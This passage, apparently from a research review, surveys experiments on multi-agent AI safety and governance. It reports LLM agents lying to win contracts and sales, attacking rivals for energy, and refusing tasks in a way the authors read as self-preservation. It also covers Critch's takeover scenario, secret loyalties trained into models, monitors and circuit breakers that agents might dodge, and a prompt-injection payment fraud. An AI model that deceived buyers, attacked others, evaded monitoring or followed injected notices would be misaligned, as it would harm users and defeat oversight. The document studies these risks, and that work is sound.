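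Tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, also give little sign that selection always favours aggression. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work by Willis and colleagues in which cooperative strategies from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually took over the population. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini retaliated and exploited players that were too trusting, while Anthropic's model was more forgiving than OpenAI's and still outperformed it. However, cooperation among agents does not guarantee safety, since sellers that cooperate can fix prices.

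### Do agents attack one another to survive?

Selection can spread aggression only if some agents are aggressive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) looked for aggression in a simulated world where agents use up energy, die when it runs out, and can gather it, share it, reproduce or attack. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food.

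GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. These percentages fit six trials per model, so 83% would be five out of six. The results don't support a simple link between aggression and model size, although Masumori and Ikegami associate aggression with larger models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, attacked as often as Pro. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

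The instructions told every agent that it could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, so the agents did not come up with the option themselves. Adding one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17% and Flash's to zero, but left Pro's at 50%. The behaviour therefore looks more like a response to how the model understands the scene than a fixed instinct. But if one sentence can suppress aggression, selection among prompts might find another that triggers it.

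In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. Three of the models that always obeyed when the path was safe, including GPT-4o, obeyed only 33% of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went in every time. Masumori and Ikegami see the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But the models that walked into the poison got only about half as far as they did on the safe path, so turning back may have been sensible, because an agent that died on the way could not collect the treasure.

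Agents in this world could reproduce, but their offspring ran on the same model with the same instructions. Selection had no inherited differences to act on, so we can't tell from the simulation whether attackers would have taken over a mixed population.

### Agents that revise their own strategy

Companies adapt to competition before they go bankrupt, and agents that can rewrite their own instructions can do the same. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with bidding for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each scenario had two bidders, with private profiles of their real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, which compared their statements with the profiles and counted false claims.

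After a bidding session, the agent reviewed what it and its rival had said and how it had done, then rewrote its own instructions. Averaged over the six models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were as follows when the instructions didn't mention deception:

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
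| Turns that contained a false claim | 48% | 63% |

The agents became much more successful and somewhat more dishonest. Dishonesty had little room to rise by the middle measure, since nearly nine in ten sessions already included a lie. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that competition creates deception, but better evidence that agents which already deceive keep deceiving when they reflect on how to win. The revising agents' starting win rate was so low that they probably had the weaker offer in most scenarios. If so, many of the contracts they won later should have gone to their rivals.

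Agents guided to revise their strategy towards honesty could also win, and Gemini won every contract this way. Ying and colleagues conclude that honesty can win but requires more rhetorical effort. Their figures don't quite support this, because the guided agents still made false claims in about 40% of turns. With this guidance, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without it. We therefore don't know how a truthful bidder would have done.

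The researchers also took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine when guided to deceive, while Qwen won 67% when guided to be honest. Exaggeration probably transfers easily because a claim like "we have done this many times" suits any contract, whereas an honest pitch depends on what the bidder can do. But a gap of three scenarios out of nine is a small basis for a general rule.

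Agents guided to deceive also became worse at recognising their own lies. Gemini and Qwen identified only about 70% of them under this guidance, but all of them under the other kinds. An owner who asked such an agent whether it had been honest would often get the wrong answer.

The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that once most of a population uses it, no rival strategy can displace it. The experiment can't show this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and there was no population for a rival to invade. The results also depend on GPT-4o's judgement as a client. The auditor agreed well with human reviewers, but a client that asked for references might have rewarded different bids.

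### Training models on what wins

Competitive training changes the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a fuller version of the method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

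The table shows the results of the fuller method. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task | Model | Gain in audience preference | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
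| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure is Qwen's 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. Llama also gained engagement, but its disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Some of the other headline pairs mix results from different models. For example, the 4.9% gain in votes was Llama's, but the 22.3% rise in election disinformation paired with it was Qwen's under the simpler method, where Qwen's vote gain was only 2.4 points.

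Small percentages still matter when a company sends many messages. At Qwen's rates, a million posts would include about 31,000 more false ones after training. False claims increased even though El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The gains in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

The harm depended on how the audience was simulated. When the simulated people had only an age, income and similar details instead of a biography, training still increased misleading sales pitches (by 18% on average) and populist campaign language (by 19%). Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou also compared their models only with untrained ones, not with one trained on randomly chosen messages, so it is hard to separate the effect of winning from the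 effect of further training on a model's own writing.

### When lying had a price

Lying cost the bidders and sellers in these experiments nothing, but two studies from 2026 added a cost. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace with 30 AI merchants and real product data. Each merchant saw some of a product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false.

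The marketplace couldn't check the claims and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation, and so its sales, by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is a level of complaints that the marketplace forgives, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, c sets the overall severity, and λ sets how much faster well-regarded sellers lose reputation. They lose it faster because buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller. In the experiment τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. A seller with 5% complaints loses nothing. One with 15% loses 0.075c if its reputation is at the bottom and 0.345c if it is at the top. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a simple penalty for every complaint.

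The penalty protected buyers by sending fewer of them to dishonest merchants, but by itself it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when the software also sent them a short note after their score fell, telling them to reconsider anything that might have cost them sales, without mentioning honesty. The rate of false features fell by about 60 percentage points in Llama and Gemma, which had lied the most, and by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A generic note sent at the same moments had no effect. Merchants went back to lying when their reputation recovered unless the lesson stayed in their memory.

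In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality item, $1 for honestly selling a low-quality one, and $6 for passing off a low-quality item as high-quality. In one version of the market, sellers could back a high-quality claim with an $8 deposit, which the buyer could collect for a $1 fee if the item was low-quality. A seller who lies about a guaranteed item earns 6 − 8q dollars on average, where q is the chance that the buyer challenges the claim. When q is above 25%, this is less than the $4 from honestly selling a high-quality item.

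With only public ratings, buyers received an average of 45.8 fakes per run. When deposits were added, they received 14.0, and sellers' total profits rose by about a third because buyers bought more. When Lei and colleagues questioned sellers in the market without deposits, all of them said they planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating no longer mattered but a deposit would still have worked.

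Deposits helped much less after sellers received messages about a price war. There were 8.0 fakes with deposits, compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. These results come from five runs with one fairly old model.

The two studies show that agents can respond to a well-designed penalty, especially if something prompts them to think about their losses. Neither study removed any sellers, so they don't show that selection removes dishonest agents. Pilgrim and colleagues' accuracy market comes closest to showing this, since it removed agents that gave wrong answers, but those agents were mistaken, not lying.

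### When competition helps

Competition improved the agents' work when their income depended on the quality customers wanted and somebody could easily check that quality. A program could grade the arithmetic, and the buyers in Lei and colleagues' study could see what they had received. Without such a check, agents compete on appearances, and AI buyers may judge appearances badly. When Yang and colleagues showed four models an honest listing and one with invented features, the models chose the one with invented features at least 80% of the time, and often almost every time.

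Some work is hard to judge even after it is done, such as a car repair that may not have been needed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates repeated dealings between AI experts who do such work and AI customers. Fraud was widespread and went unpunished because the customers chose experts mostly by price. Letting customers rely on their own past experience with an expert helped only a little. Nearly all the customers also ended up with the same expert, so the market lost the competition that was supposed to discipline experts.

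Stronger competition was not always better. Merchants in Yang and colleagues' marketplace often made up product features when many sellers offered nearly the same thing, but rarely did so when their product was distinctive. This is worrying for markets full of AI agents, because copies of one model that sell the same service are about as similar as sellers can be.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for resources in a game that everyone loses if they exhaust a shared environment. Agents lied about their planned attacks even when they hadn't been given permission to lie. They used up less of the environment when they could see how much of it was left or whether their neighbours had kept their word in the past.

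*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a theoretical condition under which competing AI providers can serve a user well even though none of them shares the user's goals. The condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's. For example, suppose one adviser wants to sell you shares and another wants to sell you bonds. Their biases are opposed, so you can learn a lot by making them compete. But if both earn commission on every trade, no mix of their goals would favor leaving your money where it is. Adding providers therefore helps only if their biases differ.

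All these forms of discipline work only if an agent or its owner stands to lose more than it gains by behaving badly. In Lei and colleagues' study, sellers stood to gain $6 by selling a fake and to lose an $8 deposit. No company could put down a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe.

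## Is it safer for one organisation or many to control the most capable AI?

The public therefore has to rely on the developers of the most capable AI not to cause a catastrophe. How safe that is depends partly on how many developers there are and who can overrule them.

This question is separate from whether to build one system or many. OpenAI ran ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and controlled all of them. Five rival countries could each run a single very capable AGI, which would divide control among them without any of them building a distributed system.

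The number of controllers can also be smaller than the number of companies. Five American companies may amount to one controller on questions where the US government can overrule them all. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic still ran the models, but the government had overruled it on who could use them. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* suggests that the government could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development.

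The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, meaning a world with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI. A singleton could run one AI system or a billion, because the definition depends on who makes the final decisions. A single American AI project would not be a singleton if China had one of similar strength. A singleton could end arms races because it would have no rivals, but nobody could remove it if it governed badly.

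### Why rival developers take risks

Suppose two companies are about to finish equally capable models, and releasing first is worth 100 to either. A safety review would cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 5%, but a company that does the review while its rival skips it will come second and earn nothing. A disaster would leave both with nothing.

If both companies do the review, each has an even chance of coming first and expects 47.5 (0.95 × 50). If both skip it, each expects 45. But if only one skips it, that company expects 90. Skipping is better for each company whatever the other does, so both skip. Both end up slightly worse off than if they had done the review, and the public faces twice the risk. A company with no rival would expect 95 with the review and 90 without it, so it would do the review unless that cost more than 5.

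In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

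It takes only one company to release a dangerous capability, so adding companies adds risk even if all of them are careful. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous capability safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the company most optimistic about safety decides for everyone.

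Competition can also spread good practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then usually became much more interested in the practice. In a public example from September 2026, Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too, according to the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

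Letting evaluators in is a small sacrifice compared with a long pause, so this example is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy a large one. Amodei also admits that although a company has more influence over others when it is ahead, being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race for the lead makes others race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) too. The extra influence isn't worth that if even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are.

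### Critch's production web

When organisations race to build the most capable AI, some cut corners on safety. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes how humanity could die out without any single person, company or AI causing it.

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that lets software combine language with planning. Rival companies use it to build assistants that study a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend decisions to its managers. Managers soon let the software direct their staff. Firms that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

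The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Construction, property, utility and materials companies join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls the result a "production web" because it can run without input from any company outside it. One company in the web develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

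Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its real objective is encoded in a large network of parameters that developers tuned for good business results and nobody can read. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would have audited. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. The courts don't help, because competition cases depend on harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices.

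Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then people rely on the companies' facilities for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended for anyone to shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of their activity benefits people. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

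Critch then varies the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports until countries with looser rules attract the companies and their economies boom. In the fastest version, software organisations that trade in a new digital currency build free houses for the public, publish news that flatters them, and within about a year begin covering the Earth with factories.

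The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce does not depend on who takes which step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than just one member. Critch thinks that fixing or closing one AI company might not change the outcome, so people also need to reduce the pressure on all of them.

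War can work in the same way. Suppose two countries each promise to annihilate the other if they detect an attack, and one country's detection system malfunctions. Everyone dies whether software launches the weapons or people launch them on its advice, because the cause is the exchange of threats. That exchange requires at least two controllers, though a malfunctioning detector is dangerous with any number.

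### Would loyal AI managers let this happen?

In a comment on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked at what point the AI managers stop serving their owners. An aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what its owner wants, would also automate its company, join the production web and produce as much as possible. Competition explains why companies produce so much, but it doesn't explain why their owners lose the proceeds.

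Christiano thought an aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading and ask for help in avoiding it. Aligned machines could also help negotiate agreements and treaties, since the disaster would be terrible for all their owners. If food and oxygen ran short, the machines would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. None of this happens in the story, so Christiano concluded that its AIs are badly misaligned, and that the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that they are misaligned.

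Critch answered with the example of an AI chief executive that obeys its board. At first it meets the board regularly so that the members can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't strike a deal, partly because of antitrust law. Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when an AI keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want.

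They also disagreed about the cost of looking after people. Critch expected companies that aim only to acquire more resources to outcompete companies that care about anything else. Christiano thought their advantage was tiny. He estimated that if owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, an owner who reinvests 95% would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold.

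The loss may be even smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, your wealth would grow about 6,900-fold and your share would fall by 31%. But if protecting people took half your income, your wealth would grow only about 105-fold and your share would fall by 99%. So Christiano's argument works if protecting people takes a few per cent of your income, but fails if it takes closer to half.

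Feeding and housing everyone would take a small part of an economy thousands of times larger than today's. Keeping people in charge could cost much more, because human approval takes time. Critch accepted that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but expected ruthless companies to gain their advantage early, before the economy had grown.

Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that governments would step in. A few large countries control most of the world economy, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, they would be warned that they were about to die, and there are few enough leaders to make a deal. Shulman noted that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more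 cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

Christiano's objection is convincing against the story as Critch told it. AI that serves its owners would not keep supplying electricity to factories while the owners suffocated. But this protects only people who have a capable AI serving them. People who own no part of the companies would depend on taxes and charity, and on governments that still needed their support. Shareholders could lose too. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live.

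Warnings may also achieve less than Christiano expected. In September 2026 Amodei warned that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and proposed slowing down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. The newsletter article reports that President Trump rejected it and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". Human executives largely agreed on much the same warning that Christiano expected from loyal AI, but did not persuade their governments. AI advisers might be more persuasive if the danger were close and easy to demonstrate.

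The other condition is that developers learn to make AI loyal in time, which Christiano now seems to doubt. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. This is consistent with the earlier reply to Critch, which held that loyal AI would prevent the disaster but did not assume people would manage to build it.

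### The dangers of a single controller

If one organisation controls the most capable AI, there is no race between developers and no web of rival companies, but there is also nobody outside the organisation with both the skill and the incentive to expose its mistakes. For example, if the only developer of advanced AI adopts a training method that makes its models deceptive, there is no competitor that would gain by publishing the flaw.

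*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists further dangers of a single controller. The controller could permanently impose values that much of the world rejects. Large institutions also tend to stagnate and drift from their original purpose. People inside the organisation would compete fiercely to control it, and such competition often favours the ruthless. Other nuclear powers might attack before the project gained an unbeatable lead, so trying to create a single controller could start a war even if that controller would have governed well.

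The post concedes that a world of many powers would face repeated takeover attempts and traps that nobody can escape alone, like the one that makes both companies skip the safety review. It mainly argues that researchers have neglected these worlds because people wrongly assume that a single controller is safer. This is a fair complaint, but listing the dangers on each side can't settle which is worse.

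### Should the West have one AGI project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the options in more detail. It considers merging the Western companies' AGI work into one project, probably closely tied to the US government, while China continues its own work.

| | How merging could make things safer | How merging could make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western companies | The project has no Western rival | Companies stop competing on safety |
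| Racing with China | Pooled computing power extends the US lead, which leaves time to pause | China merges its own projects and speeds up, while bureaucracy slows the US |
| Theft of models | There are fewer security systems to break into, and the government helps protect them | The project attracts earlier and more serious attacks |
| Concentration of power | Rules could limit what the project may do | No rival has similar technology, and the public gets less access to it |

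Merging the American companies could either lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Suppose the US would reach human-level AI in month 24 and China in month 30. The US could then spend up to six months on safety before China caught up. If merging brought the American date forward to month 20, the US would have ten months. But if China responded by finishing in month 25, the US would have only five. Forethought adds that a government which had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

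Forethought thinks a single project's models would probably be harder to steal, but that thieves would put more effort into stealing them. Merging the companies' projects might therefore keep dangerous models from weaker thieves without stopping China, which has the most resources and motivation. If the merged project grew very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had.

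The clearest difference is in how much power one group could gain. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to competitors that sell theirs, so competition spreads the benefits of AI. A single project could keep a large advantage over everyone else. It could also train a secret loyalty into its models with less risk that an outside expert would find it. A leader who controlled the project might not need to rely on people, who could refuse an illegal order. To limit the project's power, its designers could let other companies adapt and resell its models, or ban it from lobbying and buying media companies. But its leaders could drop these rules once they were powerful enough, which would be easier than getting rid of competitors.

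Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether merging would be good or bad, but its best guess is that merging would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on a belief that governments could fairly easily regulate racing among Western companies. Two years later Amodei was still outlining what a US law for this might contain, so the belief remained untested. Rival companies may also be less independent than Forethought's comparison assumes, since developers sometimes train on one another's outputs.

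The alternative to one project could be two projects or two hundred. Suppose each rival has an independent 50% chance of exposing serious misconduct at another company, and each company has a 2% chance per year of having a dangerous model stolen.

| Companies | Chance that a rival exposes misconduct at a given company | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% |
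| 5 | 94% | 10% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 64% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is likely to hold more widely. The first few rivals provide most of the scrutiny, while each additional company adds another chance of theft or a reckless release. If so, a small number of controllers would be safer than either one or very many. If all the companies colluded, for example to escape regulation, somebody outside the industry would still need to stop them.

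### What one developer's delay achieves

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model tested how far one company can slow down alone. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that pretraining, the long first stage of training, would start in January at the earliest instead of in November. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

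Amodei called the six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness makes the delay a larger sacrifice for Anthropic, but it also limits how much the delay benefits everyone else. Suppose three companies would reach a dangerous capability in months 12, 14 and 15. If the first waits six months, the second still gets there in month 14, so the capability is delayed by only two months. If only the third waits, it isn't delayed at all. If all three wait six months, it is delayed by six.

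The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei also said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all the American companies paused together, they would gain at most about that much time before a Chinese developer caught up. Amodei had argued in the September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The pause could gain more time if followers depend on copying the leaders, because it would then slow the followers too.

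The forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller gain from Anthropic's delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in their model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about ten hours for each week of waiting. They think this is a slight underestimate. The gain is small because Anthropic will keep finding improvements through its other research while pretraining waits.

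Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up, because it slows the cycle in which AI helps build better AI. The project's model suggests that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

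Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because the rule applies to each new model. They are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts come from one model and are very uncertain, but both analyses suggest that the available measures would cause a delay of well under a year.

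Restraint can do more than delay dangerous capabilities. It gives Anthropic more time to improve its security and leaves it with fewer dangerous models of its own to control in the meantime. The waiting period also lets companies practise a method they may need later, which Lifland welcomes. Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors weren't alarmed, though the rise could have had other causes. If rivals conclude that they can afford to pause, the example could matter more than the delay itself.

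Restraint by one company could also backfire if it lets a less careful company take the lead. The 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy warns that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. That is a reason not to pause alone indefinitely, but if every company uses the same argument, nobody slows down.

### Many controllers, one agreement

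Developers can stop racing without merging. In the example with two companies, a penalty worth more than 45 for skipping the safety review would make doing the review the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. Each would then expect 47.5 instead of 45. They need somebody who can detect a skipped review and impose the penalty.

Amodei proposes doing this in stages, first among companies in democracies, with government help because some kinds of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult, and then with China. He opposes stopping development altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI research as soon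 as possible to show that the US is serious, and try hard to negotiate. If that failed, it would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Under the project's "Plan A", the US and China would pause frontier development for a couple of years, with measures to catch cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside politics and greed. The reception of Amodei's proposal in September supports that scepticism. But both governments would gain from avoiding a catastrophe that neither could contain, and they would not have to agree about much else.

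An enforced agreement of this kind would put something like a single controller in charge of how fast the most dangerous systems are developed, and leave other decisions to many separate companies and governments. It would also carry some of the dangers of a single controller. An agency that can inspect and stop any large training run has considerable power over the companies and countries involved, and could use it to protect a favoured developer from its rivals.

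## Can rules and institutions make a population of AI agents safe?

Agreements between developers can slow the building of powerful AI, but they don't govern the agents that already buy, sell and give one another work. Human markets rely on banks, auditors, courts and police for that. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, contains the most developed plan for giving AI agents similar institutions, in case general ability emerges from a network of agents. They propose putting the agents in a controlled market with four layers of protection: market design, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They acknowledge that many of these measures still need development.

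### How the market would work

Agents in this market would have no direct access to the open internet, the financial system or critical infrastructure. They would get outside information through approved gateways, and people would check their code, payments and messages before these took effect. A sealed market would be safest but of little use, because agents earn money by affecting the world outside. Any channel that lets an agent do useful work could also let a dangerous one cause harm, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. They prefer a market with a few channels that its operators define and watch, but concede that agents could manipulate or overload the human checkers.

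The market would be designed to make safe behaviour profitable. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Certificates could let careful agents charge more, and fees could make agents pay for harm to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicate text makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. A program could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for one that adds something new. A tiny tax on every interaction could also discourage agents from flooding others with offers.

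Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner, so that cheats could not return with a clean record. Any agents it created would be linked to the same owner. Agents that betray trust would lose their access. Before a risky job, an agent would deposit a bond in a smart contract, a program that moves money automatically when certain conditions hold. The agent would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had been malicious or negligent.

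Circuit breakers would limit runaway activity, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. They might respond to a burst of transactions, a group that takes over too much computing power, or agents that create new tools unusually quickly. They could slow a few agents or pause all non-essential activity until somebody has analysed the problem. Walls between parts of the market would prevent, for example, an agent that runs code from directly contacting one that holds data.

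To spot a group of agents whose joint ability has grown, monitors would look for sudden jumps in the problems it can solve, especially if it is also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. They would also map which agents deal with one another and look for a cluster becoming what Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core". Mapping is difficult because agents can disappear, copy themselves or act through others, and the map would show only the contacts that the market records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a software server as a message board, so a map of approved channels would have missed them, although the outage they caused might have revealed them.

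### What the other layers add

An agent would have to pass tests of its resistance to manipulation before entering the market, and retake them as the tests improved. Overseers would need a reliable way to stop the agent and any work it had passed to others, so every delegated job would have to be recorded. Other software could limit where an agent's data may go, so that an attacker who fools the agent still can't get the data out.

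The monitoring layer would combine software that checks every transaction with trained people who have the authority to intervene. Agents would probably learn to stay just below any limit they knew about, so monitors would keep some limits secret and change them. Testers would attack groups of agents as well as single agents, and investigators would have tools for tracing a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents.

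Regulation would give these rules legal force. The law can hold a company liable for harm even if no employee is clearly to blame, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar approach for groups of agents. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. Regulators could also limit the power and computing resources that one group may accumulate.

### Following a fraudulent payment

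Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent needs surgical masks and asks another company's search agent to find a supplier. A fraudster has hidden a false notice on a web page that lists a new bank account for the supplier. The search agent accepts the notice, and the purchasing agent orders a £40,000 payment to the fraudster.

An approved gateway might remove the notice before any agent reads it. Otherwise, either agent might recognise the trick, but the second agent adds little protection if both run on the same model. Limiting the search agent's permissions doesn't help, because the purchasing agent makes the payment and is allowed to. The identity rule would block an account with no registered owner, but the fraudster could have registered a shell company.

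The most dependable safeguard here is a contract that holds the money until the masks arrive. It works even if both agents believe the notice, as long as someone at the hospital confirms the delivery. An AI judge that sees only documents might accept a forged delivery note.

Monitors would probably miss one bad payment among thousands. They might detect fifty hospitals paying the same new account, and a circuit breaker could then freeze that account. Regulation would come too late to stop the payment, but it would determine who bears the loss and give insurers a reason to demand better checks.

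The same safeguards protect people much less if the buyer and seller both want a harmful deal. Suppose a lender's agent buys a list of patients who have fallen behind on their hospital bills, so that the lender can offer them expensive loans. Both agents have registered owners, the list arrives, the contract releases the money, and both agents' reputations improve. The patients suffer, but most of the safeguards protect only the parties to the contract. An access rule could still keep health data away from lenders, a human checker could ask what the list is for, or an agent could refuse.

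### When the layers share a weakness

Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to provide robust protection only if they fail largely independently. A shared cause of failure would undo most of the benefit. If each of four layers misses 20% of harmful transactions and the misses are independent, 0.16% get past all four. That rises to 4% if three of the layers rely on the same AI model and miss the same transactions.

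This could easily happen, because the plan uses AI to judge contracts, decide who loses a bond, watch transactions and attack the market in tests. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to provide the AI judges. But two independent bodies can rent the same model, so the market would also need a rule about which model lineages the judges come from.

### Written rules and enforced rules

The best experimental evidence for this kind of institution comes from a small simulated market. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. The firms could collude without exchanging messages by each concentrating on a different product.

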